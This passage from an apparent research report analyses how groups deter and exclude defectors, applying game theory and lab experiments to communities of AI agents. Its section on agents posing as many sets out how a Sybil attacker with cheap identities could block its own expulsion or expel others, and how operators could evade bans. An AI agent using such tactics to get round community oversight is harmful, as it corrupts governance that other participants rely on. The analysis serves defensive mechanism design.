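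Suppose that 10% of members leave after each round.

1. An established member that defects against another gets 2 instead of 1, so it gains 1.
2. It has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, when it would have to return as a newcomer. To deter it, a round as a newcomer must cost at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11.
3. Established members achieve this by defecting against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then expects to lose about 0.05 in its first round, while an established member expects to earn about 1.06.

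The average payoff is about 0.947 a round, compared with 1 under permanent names. The other 5% is lost because an established member who exploits a newcomer gains only 1, while the newcomer loses 2. In general, the average is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members that leave each round.

Trusting newcomers except after a round in which somebody defected would hardly ever help them in a large community, because somebody defects by mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when such mistakes happen, no arrangement does significantly better than requiring dues, meaning that newcomers must accept poor treatment at first.

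The loss increases with turnover, reaching 11% if 20% of members leave each round. If more than about 38% leave, then by the same arithmetic even exploiting every newcomer would not deter defection. A community of AI agents could have turnover this high if owners start many of their agents for a single task.

An entry fee for each new name can replace dues without waste if members are alike, but it works badly if some are much richer than others. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to a rich member than to a poor one. With the same 10% turnover, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich member. A poor member would then stay away, because it can expect to earn only about 10 during its whole time in the community.

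Friedman and Resnick prefer names that people can obtain only once. An intermediary issues each person a single certificate for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which name belongs to whom. Members distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest newcomers get one and no longer have to pay dues. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggest handing out such identities at in-person gatherings, so that nobody can collect two. Since one person can run any number of AI agents, a similar scheme for agents would have to apply the limit to the person or company behind them.

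### One party posing as many

An offender can also hold many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The attack can defeat an expulsion vote under any of the rules that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen considered.

| Rule for expelling a member | What extra identities allow the cheat to do |
|---|---|
| One vote is enough | Expel anyone with a disposable identity, and lose only that identity if the group retaliates |
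| A majority must agree | With nine extra identities, control 10 votes out of 19, enough to block its own expulsion and expel the others |
| Everyone except the accused must agree | Block its own expulsion with a single extra identity |

A group can reduce the danger by giving new identities little influence. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge and vote on its contents. New agents have the minimum voting weight and cannot review or dispute others' work until they have built a good record. An attacker with many new identities therefore gains at most the minimum weight for each one.

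If the minimum weight is 0.05 and ten trusted agents have a weight of 1 each, an attacker needs 200 new identities to match them. Johnson concedes that a program can create thousands of agent identities at almost no cost. A patient attacker could also wait while its identities earn trust. Johnson concludes that voting weights have to be combined with limits on how fast anyone can create identities, registration costs for operators, and checks for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

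### What to exclude when the offender is an AI agent

After an offence, a group could refuse to deal with the running copy of the model that committed it, every agent that uses the same model, or every agent with the same operator (the person or company in charge of the agent).

Excluding the copy harms nobody else, but the operator can start another with the same model and instructions. If the group accepts the replacement immediately, exclusion does not deter defection. If the group fully accepts it after one round, the operator has been excluded for only that round. In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, the group would then have to catch about 69% of defections to deter them, instead of 7%.

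The copy may not learn from its exclusion either. Johnson points out that many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent punished in one round may know nothing about it in the next. He therefore argues that a group has to contain such agents as well as try to deter them. His protocol starts with warnings, then limits how fast an agent can act, suspends its privileges and finally bans it. The system enforces these restrictions whether or not the agent remembers them, so they limit the damage even from agents that don't change their behaviour. Agents with memory and attentive operators may change theirs to avoid the next penalty.

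Johnson's simulations do not test this argument. He ran two scenarios 30 times each with 100 agents, 10% of them malicious in one scenario and 20% in the other. The penalties never came into force, and removing them changed nothing. Yet he also reports that between 3% and 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents were wrongly punished, which is hard to reconcile with penalties that were never used.

Excluding a model makes most sense when the fault is in the model itself, because other copies are then likely to share it. Exclusion can contain the problem and may pressure the developer to fix it. But it also shuts out operators whose agents have done nothing wrong, which weakens their reason to comply. An operator may also be able to hide which model it uses.

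Deterrence is more likely to work on the operator, which usually remembers past penalties, expects to stay in business and can repair or switch off its agents. Johnson's protocol notifies the operator when penalties become serious. He notes that laws such as the EU AI Act also hold organisations responsible for the behaviour of the AI systems they deploy.

Suppose an operator runs ten agents in the group, each earning as much as the one in the earlier example. If the group permanently excludes all ten after one defection, the operator loses 720 instead of 72. The group then needs to catch only one defection in 144. But a false exclusion also costs ten times as much, and even a justified one removes nine agents that may have done nothing wrong. The operator might also avoid the penalty by registering another company, so the problem of cheap names returns, although setting up a company usually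 costs more than opening an account.

The group also has to decide what to do about agents that malfunction. Johnson proposes treating random errors as a sign of a fault, and errors that consistently favour bad contributions as a sign of hostility. A faulty agent would go into quarantine for a limited time, with less voting weight, and could return to full membership once its operator had repaired it. Ali and Miller's case for readmission holds even if the offender has not changed, but an operator can change an AI agent before it returns, and the group may be able to test the new version first. An operator can also put a different model behind an established name, so a good record is less reliable for an AI agent than for a person.

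## Theory: expelling a member the group depends on

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen assume that all members of the tribe are equally useful and suffer equally in exile. In many real groups, some members would suffer little if expelled, so the threat does not deter them. And if the others cannot manage without a particular member, they may not want to expel that member.

### Kinds of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that one party's power over a second equals the second party's dependence on the first. You depend on someone more if you badly want what they control, and less if you can easily get it elsewhere. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, and the same agent can be powerful in one group and weak in another.

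A member with a good outside option depends little on the group, whereas the group depends heavily on an indispensable member. The two traits often occur together, but a specialist whose skills are useful to only one group is indispensable and has nowhere else to go, and a worker with ten job offers may be easy to replace.

Some members control the vote on exclusion or the channel that puts it into effect. If agents check a registry to see whom to avoid, the member that runs the registry can leave its own name off. Its chance of exclusion, p in the deterrence condition, then falls to zero, so the threat of exclusion doesn't deter it, however much it would lose.

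An expelled member may also be able to take allies with it. The group then loses those allies too, and the outcast has someone to work with outside the group. Finally, an outcast may be able to retaliate, for example by publishing what it knows about the others or by attacking their systems.

### An illustration with invented numbers

In the earlier example of the deterrence condition, a member gained 5 by defecting and lost 8 a round if the group shut it out. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, its total loss was 72. Suppose the member can earn almost as much elsewhere, so that it loses only 0.2 a round. Its total loss is then 1.8, less than the 5 it gains, so even certain exclusion does not deter it.

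The others might still expel it to stop the damage. Suppose each of them earns 8 a round while it defects, 6 a round after expelling it, and 10 a round once they have found a well-behaved replacement. Putting up with it forever is worth 80 to each of them. If a replacement takes k rounds to find, expelling it is worth

60 + 40δ^k

because each of them earns at least 6 in every round, and another 4 in every round after the replacement arrives. Expulsion is worth 81.3 if the search takes six rounds and 79.1 if it takes seven, so it pays only if the group can find a replacement within six rounds.

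Other kinds of power shorten the time available.

| The member's power | What changes in the example | Longest search for which expulsion pays |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to replace | Nothing | 6 rounds |
| Allies leave with it | The others earn 5 a round until they replace it | 4 rounds |
| It retaliates once | Each of the others immediately loses 10 | 2 rounds |
| The group can produce nothing without it | The others earn 0 until they replace it | 2 rounds |
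| It controls the vote | The others cannot expel it | None |

If the outcast could cause each of the others a loss of more than 20, expelling it would not be worthwhile even with a replacement ready.

### Unequal members in repeated games

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a public goods game in which players differ in income and productivity. Each round, player i receives an income of e_i, and whatever the player contributes to the shared fund is multiplied by the player's productivity, r_i. There are n players, and the game continues after each round with probability δ.

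Players in this model cannot expel anyone. They can only stop contributing themselves. But the model also applies to permanent exclusion if an outcast keeps its income and loses its share of the fund, because it is then no better or worse off than if everyone had stopped contributing. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation is possible only if, for every player with an income,

(δ/n) × (sum of r_j e_j over the other players) ≥ (1 − r_i/n) × e_i

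The left side is the player's share of what the others put in, discounted by one round. The right side is what the player gains by keeping its own income for a round. A richer player gains more by defecting, and the others have less to withhold from it. Full cooperation therefore always becomes impossible once one player's share of the total income passes some threshold.

If two players have equal incomes and both have a productivity of 1.6, they can cooperate fully when δ is at least 0.25. If one has three times the other's income, δ has to be at least 0.75. If one has more than 80% of the total income, they can't cooperate fully however patient they are.

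Hauser and colleagues tested the model on 436 people, whom they recruited online and paired for at least 20 rounds. Each pair had a total income of 100 tokens a round. The table compares the lowest δ that satisfies the condition with the contributions of the 203 pairs who finished the game.

| Incomes | Productivities, in the same order | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of income contributed |
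|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Impossible | 45.5% |

Income inequality did no harm when the richer player was also more productive. That player got back 95% of what it contributed, so it had little reason to defect.

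The second row is harder to explain, because a game of at least 20 rounds should give people enough reason to cooperate. One possible explanation is that people make mistakes, which makes permanent punishment too harsh. In simulations by Hauser and colleagues, cooperation usually depended on a strategy that stops contributing for one round after a defection and then starts again. The richer player in the second row gains 15 by defecting and loses only 5 from a round without cooperation. Excluding a rich member for one round may therefore fail even where permanent exclusion would work.

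In the last row, no threat of exclusion could produce full cooperation, because the richer player would end up with 72.5 tokens if both players gave everything and 75 if it stayed out. In the experiment, the richer players gave 39.7% of their income and ended up with 79.5 tokens a round on average. The poorer players gave 62.9% and ended up with 43.5, still much better than the 25 they started with.

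Some of these pairs seem to have settled on expecting less of the richer player. In 12.4% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had. If a pair did this every round, the richer player would get 90 and the poorer player 40. Both would be better off than if they separated, and a δ of 0.37 would be enough to sustain this. A group may therefore get more from a powerful member by asking less of it. The experiment cannot show whether larger groups would accept this, since each person had only one partner.

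*Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to groups of any size. It compares the division of income that sustains cooperation at the lowest possible δ with the division that produces the most. Both give more to productive members, but the one that produces the most is generally more unequal. A community of AI agents that gave most of its resources to its most capable member could therefore produce more but find it harder to keep that member cooperating.

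Hübner and colleagues also find that larger groups allow less inequality if productivity does not grow with group size. When cooperation is as robust as possible, the highest income is at most (n − 1)/(n − r) times the lowest, where n is the number of members and r is the highest productivity. With ten members and a highest productivity of 2, the richest member's income can be at most 12.5% higher than the poorest member's.

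### The veto player

Cooperative game theory studies how the members of a group might divide what they produce, assuming they can make binding agreements. In a simple game, every coalition either wins a prize or gets nothing. A veto player is a member without whom no coalition can win.

*The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which four parties, A, B, C and D, need an 80% majority to divide $100 million. Reaching 80% requires A, B and either C or D. Suppose A and B offer C $10 million for its votes. D would sell its votes for $5 million, C would then accept less, and the two would keep underbidding each other until the one that joins gets nothing.

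The core of a game is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by breaking away. Here it contains every division that gives all the money to A and B. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) states the general result. If a simple game has veto players, the core consists of the divisions that give them everything. If it has none, the core is empty, so some coalition can always do better by breaking away.

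This makes the threat to expel a veto player hard to believe. If A breaks a norm, the other three cannot expel it without losing the whole $100 million, unless someone else can take its place. The result also suggests that A can demand a high price for staying.

The theorem implies that C and D are in a weak position, because each can replace the other. But A will not necessarily get its way, because it cannot win anything alone either, and the core includes the division that gives all $100 million to B.

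A veto over production is different from a veto over expulsion. If everyone except the accused has to vote for expulsion, each of them has a veto, so an offender needs only one ally to stay. If a single vote is enough to expel, nobody can block an expulsion, even of a member the group cannot replace.

### Remedies

Emerson lists four ways the weaker party can reduce an imbalance of power. It can learn to want less of what the stronger party controls, or find another source. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, for example by giving it status. Or it can join with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives.

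**Finding a replacement first.** If a replacement takes ten rounds to find in the illustration, each of the other members gets about 74 by expelling the member immediately, 80 by putting up with it indefinitely, and about 87 by keeping it until the replacement is ready. Waiting is better than immediate expulsion however long the search takes, provided the member doesn't find out and retaliate.

This makes expulsion worthwhile, but it doesn't deter the member, which still loses only 1.8. It helps more with an indispensable member that has nowhere else to go, because that member has reason to fear being replaced. Communities of AI agents may be able to replace a member quickly by starting another model, but that won't help if they depend on the member's private data, computing power or customers. Browsers have a similar difficulty expelling certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch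 for websites' identities, because the websites need time to switch to another one.

A group could partially exclude a member, suspending some of its privileges while keeping most of what it contributes. But a member that is free to leave will not accept a penalty worse than leaving. In the illustration, the member would leave rather than lose more than 0.2 a round, so partial exclusion cannot deter it either.

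A penalty short of expulsion can deter a member that would lose 8 a round outside the group. If each defection permanently lowers the member's payoff by a tenth of that, the member gains 5 by defecting but loses 0.8 a round, or 7.2 in all. The others are more likely to carry out this threat than a threat of expulsion because they give up much less.

**Making membership worth more.** Exclusion would deter the member in the illustration only if the member lost about 0.56 a round by being expelled. The group could create that loss by giving it an extra 0.36 a round for as long as it behaves. The nine others would each contribute 0.04, and their earnings would rise from 8 to almost 10.

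The payment works only if the group would expel the member for defecting. The member may also demand a larger payment. Each of the nine gains 2 a round from the member's good behaviour, so together they would be willing to pay up to 18 a round.

A group can solve the problem of an indispensable member with nowhere else to go by binding itself in advance to software that automatically expels every defector. Such a member would lose 72 by defecting, so it complies, and the group never has to do without it.

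The same rule can make things worse when the member has a good outside option, because the member defects anyway and the software expels it. If finding a replacement takes ten rounds, each of the others ends up with 74 instead of the 80 they could have had.

Powerful members can make commitments too. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe a 1981 model by Thompson and Faith in which players commit to punishments in order of rank. The highest-ranking player gets the outcome it likes best, which in a prisoner's dilemma means it defects while everyone else cooperates. A group would therefore benefit from agreeing on its rules before any member is powerful enough to dictate them, and from ensuring that no single member can change the software.

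**Joint action.** When a member has a good outside option, it is usually because other groups will deal with it. Suppose each group that excludes the member reduces its payoff by another 0.2 a round. If two groups exclude it, its total loss is 3.6, which is too little to deter defection. If three do, the loss is 5.4, which is enough, provided all three keep excluding it.

Medieval merchants had a similar problem with foreign rulers, who could seize their goods or refuse to protect them. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* argues that a single merchant could do little to deter this by refusing to come back, because the ruler of a city with many visitors would hardly miss one merchant's taxes and could gain more by taking his goods.

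Acting together gave the Maghribi traders more influence. Around 1050, the ruler of Sicily charged them a 10% duty, although Islamic law specified 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra duty.

An embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant's taxes matter more to the ruler, so he has good reason to treat returning merchants well. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* concludes that merchants needed guilds to coordinate embargoes and to punish members who ignored them. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute the need for punishment. In their version of the model, a guild has to be able to limit its membership, but it doesn't need to punish members to keep an embargo going.

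A shared blocklist could help AI agents coordinate an embargo quickly, but it would not remove the temptation to trade secretly with the excluded agent, which could offer them better terms.

### What a powerful member has to lose

Power does not always protect an offender, because dependence can be mutual. Emerson points out that when two parties depend equally on each other, each may still have a great deal of control over the other.

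Suppose a member would lose 8 a round outside the group and would take ten rounds to replace. If the others expelled it immediately instead of tolerating it, each of them would lose about 6 in total, and the member would lose 72. The others have a reason to relent, but the member would be taking a large risk by relying on that. They would carry out the threat if each of them valued punishing a wrongdoer at a little more than 6. That is more than the "little morality" that settled the final vote in the tribe, but far less than the 72 the member would lose.

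A large operator may supply much of what a community of AI agents needs and also earn most of its income there. How easily it could move its business elsewhere is then a better guide than its size to whether exclusion would deter it.

Groups sometimes expel members they depend on. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention that ancient Athens ostracised some of its most dynamic leaders, and that Amsterdam banished the philosopher Spinoza, an exceptionally gifted citizen.

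## Laboratory experiments in which people could expel one another

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, the threat of expulsion fails if voting to expel makes a member even slightly worse off, unless members get some satisfaction from punishing a wrongdoer. Economists have tested such threats by paying people to play public goods games with and without a vote to expel.

In these experiments, the researchers decide which groups can vote to expel members, so if those groups cooperate more, the vote is probably the reason. But the participants are mostly students, and they play anonymously for an hour or two and earn around $10 to $25. Being expelled costs them only a few dollars.

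### A vote in a large group

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put students at Brown University in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a common fund, which paid every member 20 cents for each dollar in it. Each member would have earned 32 dollars in a round if everyone contributed everything, but a member who kept all 10 while the others contributed everything would have earned 40.

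In the games with expulsion, members voted after every round except the last. They saw what everyone had contributed, and anyone who received votes from at least half the group had to leave for good. Outcasts could play the same game among themselves, but with only 5 experimental dollars a round, and most of them soon stopped contributing. Someone who defected in a fully cooperative group therefore gained 8 experimental dollars once and risked losing 27 in every remaining round. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, or about one US cent.

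Eight groups each played two games. Four played the first without expulsion and the second with it, and the other four played both with expulsion.

| Game | Contributions in the first round | Contributions later | Average number expelled, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | Below 20% in the last seven rounds | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | About 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
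| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% in rounds 3 to 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

First-time players who faced the threat of expulsion gave 87% in the first round, compared with 67% for those who did not. No one had voted yet, so the difference must come from deterrence rather than from the removal of the worst free riders.

Votes also worked as warnings. Members could see how many votes each person had received, and those who received some votes but were not expelled tended to contribute more in the next round. When a group expelled anyone, it expelled either its lowest contributor or its two lowest contributors in the same vote.

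Most of the expelled members had been contributing, giving about $6 a round on average. Had they stayed and kept giving, each of the other members would have received another $1.20 a round, so expelling them could cost the voters much more than the fee. The voters may have hoped to recover this by frightening others into giving more. But the vote after round 14 was the last, with only one round left to play, so an expulsion then could no longer have that effect. Several groups still used that vote to expel members who had just begun to defect.

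Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that nobody would vote to expel if all the players cared only about their own money and knew that the others did too. They conclude that some participants had other motives, such as annoyance at free riders. Such motives resemble the "little morality" in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model.

As that model also predicts, contributions fell sharply in the last round, when the threat of expulsion was gone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that the final drop is much milder in experiments where participants can talk to one another. They suspect that relying on expulsion kept members from learning to trust each other. But the same people returned to high contributions when a second game restored the threat.

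*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested a threat that participants could use only once. They could vote to expel one another after round 5 of 15, and in one version they could also vote to punish after round 10. The prospect of the second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

### A vote in a small group

A group of 16 can easily spare one member. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) used groups of six, where each expulsion removes a sixth of what the full group could produce. The 96 participants, students in Bonn, played ten rounds with a vote and ten without, and half played the voting rounds first. The fund paid each member 0.6 tokens for every token in it. Voting was free, and in a full group three votes were enough to expel someone permanently. Expelled players kept their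 10 tokens a round but received nothing from the fund.

In a fully cooperative group, a free rider gained 4 tokens but risked losing 26 a round by being expelled. Yet the groups expelled 33 of the 96 participants, 16 of them in the first two rounds. After that, the remaining members gave more than 80% of their tokens. Counting expelled participants as giving nothing, the average was still about 70%, whereas contributions fell steeply without the vote. Average earnings also rose, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

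Four of the 33 expulsions came after the tenth and final round, when losing one's place no longer had any consequences. The voters had nothing to gain and may have wanted only to show their disapproval.

In the published version of the Bonn experiment, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), the expulsion vote significantly raised contributions except in the first and last rounds, so the result does not confirm that the threat of expulsion works before anyone has seen it used. Some participants may have learned what their group would tolerate only by watching it expel someone. The Brown groups that played with expulsion twice also needed fewer expulsions the second time.

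### Gossip and the choice of partners

In both of these experiments, group members stayed together and saw everything the others did. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), people changed partners after every round. The 216 participants played the four-player game described earlier, in which each player has 10 points and the common fund doubles. Each participant played six rounds of each of three versions, never meeting the same person twice within a version.

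In the plain version, new partners knew nothing about one another. In the gossip version, each participant could write a note about one current partner, which went to the people that partner would meet next. In the third version, the people who received the notes could also vote to exclude someone before playing. Anyone who got two votes sat out the round and earned nothing, and the fund then grew by half instead of doubling.

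| Version | Average contribution in the first round, out of 10 | Average total over six rounds, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 |

The last total counts excluded participants as giving nothing. Contributions fell over time in the first two versions and rose in the third. Gossip alone therefore helped, but not enough to keep cooperation going. People who learned they were about to play with a free rider could protect themselves only by giving less.

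Excluding a player took time to raise earnings, because three players produced less than four. Individual earnings were higher than in the other versions by round 5, and group earnings by round 6, the last round, so a shorter game might have shown only the losses from exclusion.

Participants used more than 80% of their chances to write a note, and they wrote mostly about people who had given little. Groups never excluded their highest contributors. But participants had little reason to lie or keep quiet. In Ali and Miller's model, a victim who reports a cheat reveals that the victim now has one fewer partner to lose. Reports in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment didn't reveal this, because participants had no lasting partnerships. The experiment shows that gossip can lead strangers to exclude someone, but not that reports stay honest when the writer competes with the person accused.

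People can also enforce cooperation by choosing partners, without voting anyone out. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe an experiment by Page, Putterman and Unel in which participants ranked one another as prospective partners and the experimenters used the rankings to regroup them. High contributors ended up together and kept cooperating, which gave selfish participants a reason to contribute so they could join those groups. Contributions and earnings were both higher than in fixed groups, and cooperation fell less at the end than under the threat of expulsion.

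In an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, anyone could join any group, so cooperators could not keep free riders out, and little cooperation survived. Partner choice helps cooperators only if they can turn others away, which agrees with Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations of groups that approve each newcomer.

### Were more productive members spared?

In *Ostracism and Theft in Heterogeneous Groups*, Baier, Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2021) gave some members of a group a permanent advantage in production. In Innsbruck, 444 students played in groups of four for 15 rounds. In each round, a member divided 10 tokens between producing and stealing. A high-productivity member produced 24 units with the first token and 2 fewer with each further token, down to 6 with the tenth. A low-productivity member produced 18 units with the first token and also 2 fewer with each further token, down to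 nothing with the tenth. Each token spent on theft took 15 units from another member of the group.

Theft only moves units around, so a team produces the most if nobody steals. But a selfish member would put 5 tokens into theft if their productivity was high and 8 if it was low. After each round, members saw how much each teammate had stolen, but not from whom. Two votes were enough to exclude someone from the next round.

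Of the 111 teams, 24 had two members of each type and could exclude people. The table gives their results and the pay in similar teams that could not exclude anyone.

| | High-productivity members | Low-productivity members |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens put into theft per round | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Share of rounds spent excluded | 24.7% | 28.5% |
| Share of possible votes against them from high-productivity members | 33% | 53% |
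| Share of possible votes against them from low-productivity members | 49% | 35% |
| Average pay in teams without exclusion | €16.90 | €16.06 |
| Average pay in teams with exclusion | €17.60 | €14.16 |

High-productivity members spent slightly less time excluded than low-productivity members, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also stole less. After adjusting for theft in the current round, Baier and colleagues found that high-productivity members received more votes for exclusion, by about 5% of the possible total. A calculation that assumed purely selfish players had predicted that majorities would form only against low-productivity members.

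Each type voted mainly against the other, but this does not seem to have been simple prejudice. In a vote held before the first round, when nobody had stolen anything, neither type significantly favoured its own. Members of each type then stole more from the other type than from their own, which gave both sides a reason for resentment.

The possibility of exclusion reduced theft from 5.7 tokens per round to 3.5, but it did not raise average pay, and low-productivity members earned about €1.90 less. They had more to gain from stealing, so discouraging theft probably hurt them more. The rule therefore favoured the more productive members, even though voters did not spare them from exclusion.

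Members who expect to lose from an exclusion rule have a reason to oppose it. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) let groups vote on whether to adopt one. According to Baier and colleagues, a substantial and growing share of groups voted for the rule, and it raised contributions by about 80%. Its supporters contributed more than its opponents, but only when the rule was in force.

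The high-productivity members in Innsbruck were richer than their teammates but not more powerful. Teammates could benefit from their production only by stealing it, so a team lost little by excluding them. They also had no better outside option, since excluded members produced nothing, whether their productivity was high or low. Hauser and colleagues made participants depend on a richer partner but did not let them expel anyone. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would expel a member they cannot easily do without. The closest evidence comes from Bonn, where groups of six gave up the future contributions of members they expelled, but those members were no more useful than anyone else.

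### What happens after readmission

Solda and Villeval (2017), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied how excluded people behave after they return to their group. Their 208 participants in Lyon played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round began with 80 units in a shared account, and each member could take up to 20. Each member earned 0.4 units for every unit left in the account. A member who received two votes was excluded, and then received 10 units a round and saw what the others were doing.

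If everyone else took nothing, a member who took all 20 gained 12 that round, and exclusion then cost that member 22 a round. By the deterrence condition, with no discounting, the others would have to exclude such a member at least 55% of the time if exclusion lasted one round, and at least 18% if it lasted three.

Solda and Villeval fixed the length of exclusion at one round for some groups and three for others, and let a third set vote for one or three. The averages in the second column leave out rounds in which a group had fewer than three active members.

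| Length of exclusion | Average taken per member, out of 20 | Share of returning members who voted to exclude everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 16.9 | – |
| One round | 10.1 | 43% |
| Three rounds | 5.0 | 27% |
| Chosen by the group | 7.3 | 8% after one round, 50% after two, 46% after three |

In the first round, members took about 7 to 8 units if their group could exclude people and 12 if it could not. The length of exclusion made no significant difference in that round, but three-round exclusion became more effective than one-round exclusion as the game went on. Solda and Villeval also cite an experiment by Neuhofer and Kittel in which permanent exclusion had a stronger effect than exclusion for one round. Ali and Miller's case for readmission is consistent with these results because it concerns offences that only the victim sees, whereas the whole group could see who had defected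 in the laboratory games.

Groups often excluded too many people. With only two active members, a unit left in the account pays 0.8 in total, so the pair does better by taking everything. Groups had two or fewer active members 22% to 27% of the time. This is partly why exclusion did not raise average earnings, although members who were not excluded earned more.

Offenders generally behaved better after they returned. In Lyon, they reduced what they took by about 5 units more than other members did over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues found that excluded participants gave 2.9 points more after they returned than before they were excluded, while others raised their contributions by 0.3. In Innsbruck, returning members put about 0.4 fewer tokens into theft than would be expected from their past behaviour.

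Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Groups tend to exclude people after an unusually selfish round, and the next round is likely to be more typical. The experimenters randomly assigned the rules, but the participants chose whom to exclude, so the evidence that exclusion reforms offenders is weaker than the evidence that the threat of exclusion raises cooperation.

Returning members also took revenge. When one round was the only exclusion length available, 43% of returning members voted to exclude everyone else, compared with 8% when the group had chosen one round but could have chosen three. Solda and Villeval suggest that people saw a short exclusion as forgiving only if the group could have chosen a longer one. However, groups chose longer exclusions for persistent free riders, who may have been more vengeful to begin with.

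In Innsbruck, members cast an average of 1.6 votes in the round when they returned from exclusion, compared with 0.9 at other times. Once Baier and colleagues adjusted for theft, only low-productivity members in the mixed teams showed this pattern. Each earlier exclusion also raised the share of possible votes cast against a member by about 12 percentage points, even if the member was stealing no more than others in the current round. Votes cast out of revenge or because of an old offence can wrongly exclude someone, who may then retaliate.

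### Feelings about rejection

People dislike being left out even when they lose no money. Baier and colleagues cite research in which participants reacted badly to very slight ostracism by a computer. Feinberg and colleagues cite evidence that social exclusion produces brain responses similar to those caused by physical injury. In the expulsion experiments, money alone gave participants a good reason to avoid being expelled, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the wish to belong. If an AI agent has no such wish, exclusion may have to cause it a larger loss to have the same effect.

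Revenge seems to depend even more on feeling. A participant in Lyon who got everyone else excluded could earn at most 20 units in the next round, the same as each member earned in a group where everybody took everything. An agent concerned only with its own payoff would have little reason to vote that way, so readmission might be safer among AI agents than among people.

But people's willingness to expel someone at a loss to themselves may also depend on feeling, and the threat of expulsion depends on that willingness. Agents that cared only about their own payoffs would not have cast the votes that the Brown students cast after round 14. If the other agents knew this, cooperation could unravel backwards from that round.

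## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

The people in these experiments had lived with norms all their lives, and many of them voted to expel free riders even when it cost them money. Reinforcement-learning agents start without norms or any resentment of free riders, so if groups of them still learn to shun free riders, exclusion doesn't depend on human feelings.

### How such an agent learns

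Most of the agents in these studies use a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of how much reward, now and later, each action will bring in each situation. After every action it adjusts the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × value of the next situation − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. The value of the next situation is the agent's estimate for the best action it could take there.

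Suppose an agent's estimate for defecting is 20. It defects and earns 4, and the others then shun it, a situation it values at 10. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the experience was worth 4 + 9 = 13. If the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls from 20 to 19.3. The agent will keep defecting until repeated exclusion has pushed this estimate below the one for cooperating.

The agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but it sometimes acts at random because it might otherwise never discover a better one. The other agents are learning too, so an agent that learned to defect in a forgiving group may have to unlearn it when the group becomes less forgiving.

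### Choosing partners by their record

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 20 agents. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got nothing. Before choosing, an agent could see every other agent's move in its latest game. Agents were rewarded for choosing well only through the games that followed.

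When the simulation paired agents at random, they soon learned to defect every time. When they could choose, they went through four phases.

| Training episodes, roughly | What the agents learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect against everyone | Mutual defection |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To choose partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them | Exploitation rises |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect against partners who had just defected | Exploitation falls and mutual cooperation overtakes it |
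| After 15,000 | To cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors | Stable cooperation |

The agents therefore first learned to recognise cooperators as agents they could exploit. But popular agents played more games, which gave cooperators more chances to earn something, and random exploration produced enough cooperation for some agents to benefit from it.

Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move. In this simulation, that move could have been against anyone, so a defector faced retaliation from agents it had never cheated. A defector looking for a victim also could not tell an agent that always cooperated from a tit-for-tat agent that had just cooperated.

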